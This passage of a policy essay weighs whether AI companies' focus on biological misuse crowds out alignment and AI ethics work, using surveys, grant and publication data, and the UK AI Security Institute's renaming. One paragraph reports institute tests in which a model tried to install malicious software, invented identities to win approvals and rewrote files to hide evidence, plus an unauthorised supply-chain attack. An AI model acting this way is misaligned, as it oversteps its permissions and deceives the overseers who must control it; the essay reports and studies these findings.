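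Anthropic's biological filters fit this description quite well, since the company needed them to release Claude Opus 4 under its own policy. But the critic was writing mainly about alignment research, as was Nielsen when he argued that alignment makes AI easier to sell. If both kinds of work tend to end up serving the product, that tendency doesn't make biology more convenient for companies than alignment.

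Some of the safeguards are also much more demanding than a filter. Companies can remove dangerous knowledge from a model's training data, but only before training, and Karnofsky notes that retraining later would be very expensive. Protecting the weights from theft takes good security throughout the company, because one weak point can undo the rest. Anthropic said that several of its teams had to hire much faster to be ready for ASL-3. In Karnofsky's version of a threshold, a developer that cannot provide the safeguards should not release or even store the model, which probably means pausing development as the model approaches the threshold.

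Filters can also drive away customers. Anthropic promotes Claude to biologists and says the software company Benchling uses it to help researchers structure their data. Sørensen (2026) reports in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* that Anthropic's more recent limits on biological work have frustrated many legitimate researchers. Her example is SpliceCraft, a tool for designing DNA, which she says can no longer use a frontier model.

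Christina Emilie Sørensen nevertheless supports the claim about measurement. She was writing about the Danish government's June 2026 assessment that AI gives untrained people a limited advantage and competent people a significant one. In her view, companies guard mainly against novices because misuse by novices is the easiest kind to measure and prevent. A trained scientist with bad intentions asks the same questions as thousands of honest colleagues, so a filter must either let the questions through or block them for everyone. She worries that tests on novices will take up most of the effort and distract from measures with more potential, such as better screening of DNA orders.

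This claim is about displacement within biosecurity. Sørensen makes it on a personal blog and does not count how much testing goes to each kind of attacker. But the companies' thresholds lend it some support, since OpenAI defined its High rating by the help a model gives to novices.

The costs are good evidence that the biological focus is more than public relations, but they don't show that the focus is bad for the companies that bear them. A large company can afford security staff and virologists more easily than a small one. Karnofsky also hopes that developers will compete over who has the best safeguards. That competition would favour the companies that started first.

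### The case against open weights

A company that keeps its model's weights private can maintain its filters and block accounts that misuse the model. Once it publishes the weights, it loses both controls, and nobody can recall the copies. According to Semafor, officials and leading AI companies repeatedly cited biological weapons in 2023 as a reason for caution about open-source AI. If the argument succeeds, it restricts competitors of companies that sell access to private models.

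1a3orn thought the evidence behind the argument was very poor. In the critique, 1a3orn traced the citations on biological risk in a Center for the Governance of AI policy paper that warned some future models might be too dangerous to release openly. Many led back to the MIT students' exercise, which had no comparison group. Others led to statements by Anthropic, which had not published the data behind them.

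1a3orn proposed two tests for any such argument. The first is whether people could easily get the same information from textbooks or the internet, in which case the model adds no danger. The second is whether missing information is what stops people from making biological weapons. For atomic bombs, the main obstacle is getting refined uranium, so censoring physics books would achieve little.

The second test is sound, but 1a3orn's illustration of it is misleading. 1a3orn argues that if knowledge makes up only 0.1% of the difficulty, AI can remove no more than 0.1% of it. But an attack is more like a series of steps that must all succeed. If AI makes each of three independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the overall chance of success is multiplied by 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2.7, however hard the remaining steps are. That increase matters a great deal if the attacker's chance was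 one in a hundred, but a chance of one in a million would still be tiny afterwards.

In reply, one SecureBio author accepted that a comparison with Google would have made the study more rigorous, and that the paper did not show that existing open models made bioterrorism more likely. But SecureBio was mainly concerned about future models, which could act as a cheap expert tutor. The author asked sceptics whether they would bet that language models would have almost no effect on pharmaceutical research over the next three to ten years and, if not, why weapons should be different.

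A supporter of open-source AI conceded that models would probably help with weapons, as they help with most things, but pointed out that electric lighting and paper do too. By this argument, a special restriction needs evidence that AI helps with weapons more than with other work. That standard seems too strict, because a technology that helped equally with medicine and mass murder could still do more harm than good if one attack could kill millions. Other readers objected that the policy paper proposed having developers assess the risk before release, not banning existing models. 1a3orn was also unconvinced by milder proposals, and thought that compulsory insurance would in practice amount to a ban, since few people who give software away could afford it.

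The accusation about money is weaker. 1a3orn pointed out that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had funded most of the groups behind the criticised papers, and suspected that it was getting the results it wanted. A researcher at another organisation with the same funder answered that they could recall only one project in a year and a half that the funder had initiated. Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute whose researcher wrote the main paper that 1a3orn cites on the other side. The accusation is also against a charity, so it does not show that AI companies planted the argument.

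AI companies also don't all have the same commercial interest in a focus on biological misuse. OpenAI, for example, has published the weights of a model. Peppin and colleagues, who found the evidence for biological risk thin, include staff of Cohere and Mistral, which also publish model weights. If a commercial interest is a reason to distrust Anthropic's warnings, it is also a reason for some caution about their review.

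Karnofsky takes a middle position. He writes that a model that could guide a novice to a catastrophic weapon might be too dangerous to publish, but that some risks could justify guarding a private model but not giving up the benefits of an open one. The laboratory trial weakens the argument for restricting models at the mid-2025 level because of what novices might do, though it is much less relevant to stronger models or trained attackers.

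### Motive and effect

Anthropic gives two main reasons for its concern about biological misuse. A virus can spread far beyond its first victims, unlike most weapons, and cheaper DNA and equipment have removed some of the practical obstacles to making one. Anthropic describes the danger as unlikely but very serious, and says that its staff disagree about how large it is. The fact that Anthropic sells AI does not make these reasons less valid.

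Organisations that don't sell AI have reached similar conclusions. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that popular models could soon make attacks much easier to plan and carry out. Such organisations may rely partly on companies' own tests, so their agreement may not be completely independent. But biosecurity specialists worried about engineered pandemics long before companies sold chatbots.

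But Ho and Berg point out that companies also have a commercial incentive to test too little or to understate the danger, because a worrying result brings extra restrictions. Four of the eight companies they examined, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had published nothing about biological tests by June 2025. If the subject were good for business, more of them should have taken it up. A company might still benefit from general talk about the power of AI, even if a bad result for its own product would hurt it.

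The funding of the laboratory trial is similarly hard to interpret. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic co-sponsored the work. They did not control the design, but the Forum had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. A cynic expecting hype would not have predicted the result, but could still say that it suits the companies because it makes their products look safe. The cynic could also have said that an alarming result suited them, because it would have made the products look powerful, so the result cannot be evidence for the cynic's suspicion.

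None of these critics has offered better evidence from inside a company, such as a memo showing that it turned down work on another risk because the work would produce no score.

AI companies could still shift effort towards biology without anybody intending it, because progress there is easier to measure. Ngo observes that tests are unusually easy to start, which can hide how hard they are to do well. A team that can show its managers a falling rate of successful attacks on a filter will probably find it easier to ask for more staff than a team that cannot say whether it has made progress. Over a few years, this could move many people from one problem to another. Staffing and budget records would show the shift, but AI companies rarely publish them.

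## Evidence from public attention and published research

Researchers lack companies' staffing and budget records, so they have looked for displacement in what the public worries about and searches for, whom donors fund, and what scientists publish. Nearly all of this work compares existential risk with present-day harms, and it seldom examines biological misuse separately.

### Does one fear drive out another?

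In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people worry less about ordinary harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

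In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short opening texts, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read five about immediate risks, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

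Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks (such as bias, misinformation and job losses) and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. In the second, they rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be, because the researchers realised that the first question had mixed the two. In the third, they answered all three questions.

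Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of immediate harms. The researchers preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance, so the last column uses their adjusted figures.

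| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
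| Impact if they happened | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not (p = 0.051) |
| Impact if they happened | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Six of the seven changes are increases, the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts, though only one of them is clearly more than chance. The one decrease came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not reappear in the third experiment, which had more participants, who were each asked about every harm instead of one picked at random. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair reading of mixed results.

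In the third experiment, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally. The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, omits the impact ratings but quotes Hoes's careful summary that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

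The experiments did not test biological misuse. They also did not measure whether stories about terrorists make people less worried about losing control of AI, an effect the alignment researchers' objection implies. Researchers could test for this effect fairly cheaply by showing people headlines about AI and bioweapons and then asking how much they worry about loss of control.

A bigger problem is that participants can rate both dangers nine out of ten, while officials and donors have to choose between them. The researchers also collected some rankings and asked about support for a petition, but the article's test of distraction relies on the ratings. The results therefore count against the idea that fear of one AI risk makes people less concerned about another. They provide little evidence about the effects on money, laboratory time or legislation, and five headlines are little exposure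 compared with years of news coverage.

### Signs of displacement in 2023

Public interest in existential risk from AI rose sharply in the spring of 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Later that year, an AI governance researcher checked whether attention to present-day harms had fallen as a result. The researcher, who disclosed working closer to the existential-risk side of the debate, looked at policy, internet searches, social media followers, grants and the history of environmentalism. The researcher considered each kind of evidence weak alone, but together they gave some reason to doubt that displacement had happened.

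In policy, the main evidence against displacement was President Biden's executive order, which covered bias, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that autumn that talk of hypothetical harms shifts resources and legislators' attention away from existing ones, yet she called the order "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on subjects such as workers' rights, deepfakes and interference in elections, though introducing a bill takes little effort. Britain's summit was evidence for displacement, since three of its four roundtables on risks covered matters related to existential risk, while one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and domestic processes were better suited to present-day harms.

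The search data were more systematic. Google searches for five prominent ethics advocates and five organisations stayed about as common after the surge or became more common. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose. The researcher then estimated how interest in each topic moved with interest in existential risk, after allowing for general interest in AI. Most effects were indistinguishable from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and interest in copyright fell by 0.3. Both effects are fairly small, and copyright is a much broader subject than AI.

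This calculation works only if nothing else affected both kinds of search, and the researcher accepted that something probably did. In the same model, interest in existential risk slightly reduced searches for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, although it increased searches for several other people who warn about AI. The effect on searches for Christiano seems to be in the wrong direction, so the model's estimate for copyright should not carry much weight.

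Ethics advocates also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the surge than before. At least three of them, Meredith Whittaker, Emily Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, saw sudden jumps around that time. This suggests that the row over extinction gave critics of the extinction warnings a bigger audience. But people may have followed Whittaker to hear her criticize those warnings, without becoming more interested in surveillance or wrongful arrests.

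The comparison with environmentalism is the least informative of the five. People sometimes point out that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from habitat loss. The researcher thought this was because hardly any environmentalists care only about near-term harms, and that those few do complain about the focus on climate change. Perhaps more environmentalists should complain, since air pollution contributes to about 10% of deaths worldwide. Its share of deaths has fallen over three decades, while climate change became a leading campaign issue, but it might have fallen faster without the focus on climate.

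The same difficulty affects the search and follower figures, because interest in nearly every AI topic was likely to grow once ChatGPT had made AI a subject of daily conversation. The figures do rule out a collapse in interest.

Later search data suggest that the extinction warnings may have drawn too little public interest to displace much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the extinction statement and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when press reports of suicides linked to chatbots led people to look it up.

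Several of these researchers work for the Seismic Foundation and want to mobilise the public behind stricter rules, so they have a stake in which messages work. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They therefore recommend campaigning on everyday harms to win rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. If that worked, concern about present-day harms would complement work on loss of control. But they tested only messages, and nobody yet knows whether the resulting laws would cover both.

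Trippenbach and colleagues also report that about 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and that this figure has held steady. That is hard to reconcile with the fall from 67% to 36% in two years that another writer cites from a Seismic survey. Until someone explains the difference, neither trend can safely support claims about what the public has stopped worrying about.

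### Where the grants went

Funding is a better test than online searches. The 2023 review found that the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of AI ethics organisations, had made large grants that year to the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and the Distributed AI Research Institute. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present-day harms, but did not say over how many years.

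These grants make it hard to believe that ethics organisations had lost their donors. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, and the reviewer could not establish when in 2023 MacArthur had made its awards. If it decided before the spring, the awards can't show how later events affected funding. It is also unclear why the foundations promised the $200 million. They may have done so partly because warnings of extinction had alarmed them about AI in general, or because they wanted to answer those warnings, or simply because of ChatGPT.

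None of these figures allows a before-and-after comparison of alignment, biosecurity and AI ethics. That would require data on several years of grants from the same donors, starting before 2023 and divided into the three subjects. The biosecurity grants would also have to be divided into work on AI and everything else.

The donors' identities still give some indication of which research could have lost money. Ford and MacArthur were funding ethics research, while Open Philanthropy, which funded most of the groups behind the biological-risk papers that 1a3orn criticised, belongs to the existential-risk side. If the two kinds of donor rarely consider the same applicants, a larger biosecurity budget is unlikely to reduce ethics grants and could more easily reduce alignment grants. Detailed grant records would therefore be most useful for testing the alignment researchers' objection.

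### What companies and universities publish

Published papers are easier to count than grants. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. They identified 1,178 of these as being about safety and reliability, and used a language model to sort each into a single category based on its title and abstract.

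Companies' safety papers increasingly focused on alignment and on testing and evaluation. By the end of the period, research on ethics and bias came almost entirely from universities. Companies also published little about what happens once people use their products. Strauss and colleagues counted eight company papers on misinformation and nine on medical settings, compared with 53 academic papers on each topic, after adjusting for how many of a paper's authors worked at each institution. Overall, universities published only a little over twice as many papers on generative AI as companies did.

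Companies' alignment research sped up in the same years that they expanded their biological tests, which seems to count against the claim that biology displaced alignment. But the alignment category is broad. It covers making a model helpful and responsive to its users as well as stopping it from deceiving them or seeking power, so a paper on following instructions more accurately counts as much as one on preventing loss of control. Many alignment researchers would care only about the second kind of work. Alignment research might also have grown faster without the biological work.

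The decline of bias research at companies fits the AI ethics scholars' complaint better. Strauss and colleagues attribute the shift in companies' research to commercial pressure and to a philosophy of existential risk in which the model itself is the source of danger. They cannot separate the two causes with their data. A company might stop publishing on bias because its staff are preoccupied with superintelligence, or because its lawyers don't want to publicize evidence that its product discriminates.

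An institution might also have continued the research but stopped publishing it. Public research output fell between 2023 and 2024 at several of the institutions, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have been withholding papers for competitive reasons. Paper counts are even less reliable as a measure of biology research, because researchers sometimes have good security reasons to keep their results private.

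The study has no category for biological misuse. A paper on blocking weapons questions might go under privacy and security, which includes misuse by bad actors, while a test of a model's knowledge of virology would probably go under testing and evaluation. Misuse of models for ransomware or phishing belongs in another category, on risks after release. The researchers also left out system cards, where companies report many of their biological tests. Somebody could re-sort the same papers to separate biological misuse, other misuse and loss of control, which would be much more informative for this dispute.

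Outside their research papers, companies seem to emphasise misuse. Strauss and colleagues observe that companies' occasional disclosures about real-world risks deal almost exclusively with malicious users and leave out harms from ordinary commercial use, such as addictive chatbots. But this emphasis on misuse is not necessarily an emphasis on biology. The malicious users in their example, a 2025 report by Anthropic, were committing recruitment fraud, writing malware and running networks of fake accounts.

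### Two research communities

How easily one field can take researchers from another depends partly on whether they already work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025) used co-authorship to study this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (unrelated to the similarly titled paper by Khlaaf and colleagues). They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. The two fields were almost the same size, with 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 mixed.

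Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations took place within one community. Safety and ethics researchers were also somewhat harder to connect through chains of co-authors than chance would predict. Chains of five steps or fewer linked 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

The division looks less severe in the study's details than in its headline figure. Roytburg and Miller limited their network analysis to the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and they classified 51% of these as having worked on both subjects or on mixed papers. Many of them may be specialists with a passing interest in the other field, since a single paper with its keywords is enough for an author to count as mixed. Still, that much overlap does not fit well with the idea of two communities that barely meet.

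The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, which the paper presents as a sign of fragility. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the dependence on a few well-connected people therefore comes from the structure of the whole network, and only a little comes from the split between safety and ethics.

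This separation makes it less likely that one field will draw researchers away from another. A sociologist who studies how welfare offices use automated decisions, for example, may have all her co-authors, conferences and job prospects in AI ethics. She couldn't apply for money from a new budget for testing chatbots on virology, so she would probably carry on as before. Researchers move most easily to neighbouring fields, where the work requires similar skills and employers already know them.

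The same separation makes each community more likely to neglect the other's subject, even if neither takes researchers from the other. If the sociologist never meets the engineers who monitor chatbots for weapons questions, perhaps nobody will ask them whether their filter flags Arabic speakers more often than English speakers. When a government then asks the engineers to list AI risks, they will list the ones they know. Roytburg and Miller see this pattern in official documents. They argue that the International AI Safety Report concentrates on technical control and existential risk and largely neglects bias, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics does not engage with long-term catastrophe.

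This reasoning is weaker for students choosing a field, and for alignment and biological testing, which share employers and some engineers. Roytburg and Miller did not measure the boundary between those two areas. They had no separate group for biosecurity, and many biosecurity specialists publish in biology and policy journals rather than at computer science conferences.

### How experts rank the risks

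We can also judge whether biology has had too much attention by comparing the agenda with what experts fear. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. It was a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The experts estimated how much harm each of 24 risks would do over five years, first if organisations carried on as they were and then if they made practical, affordable efforts to reduce the risk.

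The table gives the average probability of a catastrophe, which could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or less tangible harm on a similar scale, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

| Risk | If nothing changes | With practical mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
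| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

When all the experts picked up to three risks that worried them most, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, which was also the most common choice here. Concentration of power came next, at 23.5%, followed by disinformation and influence, at 22.1%.

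The weapons category covers malware, autonomous weapons, explosives and the rest of CBRN as well as biology, so an expert thinking only about cyberattacks would have chosen it too. "Dangerous capabilities" is even harder to interpret, because it includes both designing weapons and a model's ability to deceive people or copy itself. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon would plausibly belong in both categories. The results therefore don't support putting biology first, and they can't be used to rank biological misuse against misalignment.

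The results are somewhat awkward for alignment researchers because the experts did not rate misalignment clearly above weapons, and the difference between 17% and 21% is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. However, a five-year forecast with a threshold of a million deaths is a poor test of MIRI's argument, which is about extinction. At that threshold, a pandemic that killed two million people and a machine that killed everyone would both count as catastrophic.

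AI ethics scholars can find more support in the study. Two of its leading concerns, concentrated power and disinformation, fall well outside the CBRN weapons and cyberattacks that companies' safety frameworks usually list. Even with mitigations, the experts gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, including discrimination and loss of privacy. This is either a strong argument for a broader agenda or a sign that the experts overestimated the chance of disaster. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme events much higher probabilities than practised forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. Each expert estimated harm only for risks they claimed to know about, and 34 people covered environmental harm.

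On average, the panel's experts each claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks, which is a small piece of evidence that they are not narrowly specialised. They probably overstated their expertise somewhat, but if even half of these claims are true, many of them could move between subjects when funding shifts, which the co-authorship figures alone would not suggest.

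## Evidence from governments and company safety frameworks

Governments and AI companies publish and revise lists of the risks they plan to test for. When they drop a risk, the timing and the official reasons give some idea of what displaced it. The clearest example is Britain's AI Safety Institute, which began in 2023 with a remit that included bias. It lost that part in 2025, when a minister renamed it and put chemical and biological weapons first among its concerns.

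### The institute's first remit

Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the end of its AI summit. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme possibility of humanity losing control of AI completely.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a fuller plan from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), named four subjects for early tests. The table lists them and shows what happened to each after the institute was renamed.

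| Subject in 2023 | What the institute planned to test | After February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Help with cybercrime, biology, chemistry, disinformation and obtaining weapons | The main focus, with chemical and biological weapons named first |
| Societal impacts | Privacy, manipulation, biased outputs and discrimination | Bias excluded, but work on AI's influence over people continues |
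| Safety and security of AI systems | Whether safeguards withstand determined attackers | Continues |
| Loss of control | Whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to attempts to intervene | Continues, with teams for alignment and control |

The plan included bias, but its inclusion was never certain. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* had already argued that bias and discrimination were best dealt with through other national and international processes. Matt Clifford, who helped Sunak organise the summit, told a parliamentary committee that he thought unacceptable bias was a safety risk, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The two positions are compatible, since a government can regard bias as a safety risk and still leave others to deal with it.

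### The announcement of February 2025

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed Sunak's, announced the new name, "AI Security Institute", at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. His first examples were chemical and biological weapons, followed by cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

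Kyle's reason was that his department dealt with those subjects elsewhere. It ran the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and it had a programme on AI assurance, which means checking that organisations are adopting AI safely and responsibly.

Kyle also maintained that very little had changed. He said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change". In a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), he said the team had always focused on security. A spokesperson went further, telling the news site UKTN that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute".

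That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, which had societal impacts as one of its four subjects. Meyer (2025), in the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, adds that the institute had invited grant applications on topics such as AI that reinforces bias in transport or emergency services. The spokesperson could still be right about how staff spent their time. If only a few people had been testing for bias, the decision stopped very little work, although it ruled out any expansion.

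In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the agency's work. He said the government had promised to tackle a range of harms through the agency, and that it was unclear whether it still had a plan for them. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology.

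Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. He told UKTN that security and transparency support each other rather than compete. He said that if the government stopped looking at companies' training data, it would leave decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms.

Kyle's answer deals with part of this. Moving a subject to another team does not end the work, and a department that funds fairness research may be better placed to oversee it than one that works with the Ministry of Defence. But the institute has access to models that the other programmes lack. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* advertises "priority access to top models", and the institute tests many of them before release. Researchers with a fairness grant cannot examine an unreleased model unless its developer lets them.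 So even if spending on bias stayed the same, the government lost its best chance of finding a bias problem before the public did.

### Biology or national security?

The rest of Kyle's announcement fits better with a general turn towards national security and crime than with a focus on chemical and biological weapons displacing attention to bias, although he listed those weapons first.

The institute's plans had included both biological misuse and bias from the start. Kyle mentioned a clear upward trend over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. These may have included biology, but he did not specify, and he cited no new finding about it.

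The new team Kyle announced would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse. People were already using AI to make such images, so the institute took on one present-day harm just as it gave up another. Kyle seems to have sorted risks by whether they were matters for the police and security services, with little regard for whether the harm had already happened.

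Fear of pathogens also cannot explain why he ruled out work on freedom of speech. He may have done so to stay out of American arguments about censorship and political bias in AI, although the government never gave that reason.

The timing suggests American influence too. In the same week, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The Independent reports that the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security. President Trump had recently rescinded Biden's order on AI, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Meyer thought Britain was falling into lockstep with Trump. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), an article on the international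 law blog Opinio Juris, also says the change aligned with new American priorities. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that Birtwistle connected the renaming with the refusal in Paris and saw a move from "safety" towards "national security".

These are outsiders' interpretations, and the ministers' private discussions might contradict them. Still, Kyle's letter also cited cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, so his case for a security institute would have been nearly as strong without biological weapons. Including them may have made the change easier to defend, because bias seems less serious at the end of a paragraph that starts with weapons of mass destruction.

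In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf, a prominent critic of the focus on CBRN weapons, concentrated on the institute's partnership with military scientists. She did not treat the renaming as a choice between weapons and bias. She took the partnership to mean that the government was turning its attention to the use of advanced AI in defence, and welcomed the signs that the institute might investigate the risks. But she worried that superficial testing would give unsafe military systems official approval. She wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry, but the government had announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day as the new name.

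### What happened to loss of control

If attention to weapons crowds out attention to misalignment, we would expect an institute that had just made weapons its top priority to do less about loss of control. Meyer wrote that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on AI running amok.

But Kyle ended his letter by citing the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Kyle warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users, and that the country must not ignore them.

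Ministers often end letters with such sentences, so the AI Security Institute's later spending is better evidence. In July 2025 it launched a fund of more than £15 million (about $20 million at the time) for alignment research, described in its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

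By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and had awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and the other backers included Microsoft, Anthropic, charities, and public bodies in Canada and Australia, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The total therefore overstates what the institute itself spent on alignment grants. But when the institute persuades others to contribute, it adds to the funding for alignment research instead of crowding it out.

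In a recruitment notice, the AI Security Institute described its own Safeguards Analysis team, which works against misuse, and its Control and Alignment teams, which work against loss of control. The first grant scheme it opened under its new name also covered both subjects. It offered up to £200,000 for research on protecting critical industries, preventing misuse, or keeping AI systems under human oversight and control, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.

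Some of the UK AI Security Institute's most prominent findings in 2026 concerned misbehaving models rather than dangerous users. In one test, Anthropic's Mythos model tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence, without specific instructions to do any of this. Researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. On 23 October 2026, the institute published an investigation into why Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Three days later it published two studies of biological AI tools. One found that removing dangerous data before training worked well as a safeguard for openly available protein models, but that later training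 might undo it.

The AI Security Institute's change of plan on alignment grants is evidence the other way. In February 2026 the government said a second round would open that summer, and a notice on the institute's *Our priority research areas* repeated the plan. By August the institute was telling applicants that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason.

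Two months later, Britain announced that its October 2026 budget would include £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab and an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* also reports a further £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models.

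The £165 million of public money for biology is about six times what the alignment fund had awarded. The comparison is misleading because the lab will use AI to detect and track biological threats, so the money might otherwise have gone to ordinary pandemic preparation. Alignment researchers whose grant round had just disappeared could still reasonably resent the difference. The same package also gave the institute itself £120 million, nearly twice its annual budget, which Mint's *AI oversight* reports as about £66 million. That money will support testing and research generally, and the government has not said how much will go to alignment.

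The British case therefore gives little support to the alignment researchers' objection, since loss of control stayed on the government's agenda and received more funding while ministers were talking mainly about weapons and crime. The case better supports the AI ethics scholars' complaint that bias dropped off the agenda, but it is only weak evidence that biology was the reason.

### The American and European lists

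The United States set up an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology after Biden's 2023 order, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department announced that the centre would evaluate AI for "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but did not name loss of control or discrimination.

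Of the government cases, this one looks closest to what the alignment researchers fear. But the administration presented the change as a way to help American companies innovate, and it associated earlier safety work with censorship and excessive regulation. Biology was one of the few subjects to survive that hostility, probably because officials could describe it as national security. If nobody had worried about AI and pathogens, the administration is unlikely to have replaced that work with research on loss of control. It might have had one less reason to keep the centre, which gets only $10 million a year, according to Mint.

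A list of examples also does not exclude other work. A centre that tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks may well notice when a model acts without permission.

The European Union's AI Act instead places duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, which the law calls systemic risk. They can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that companies that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria.

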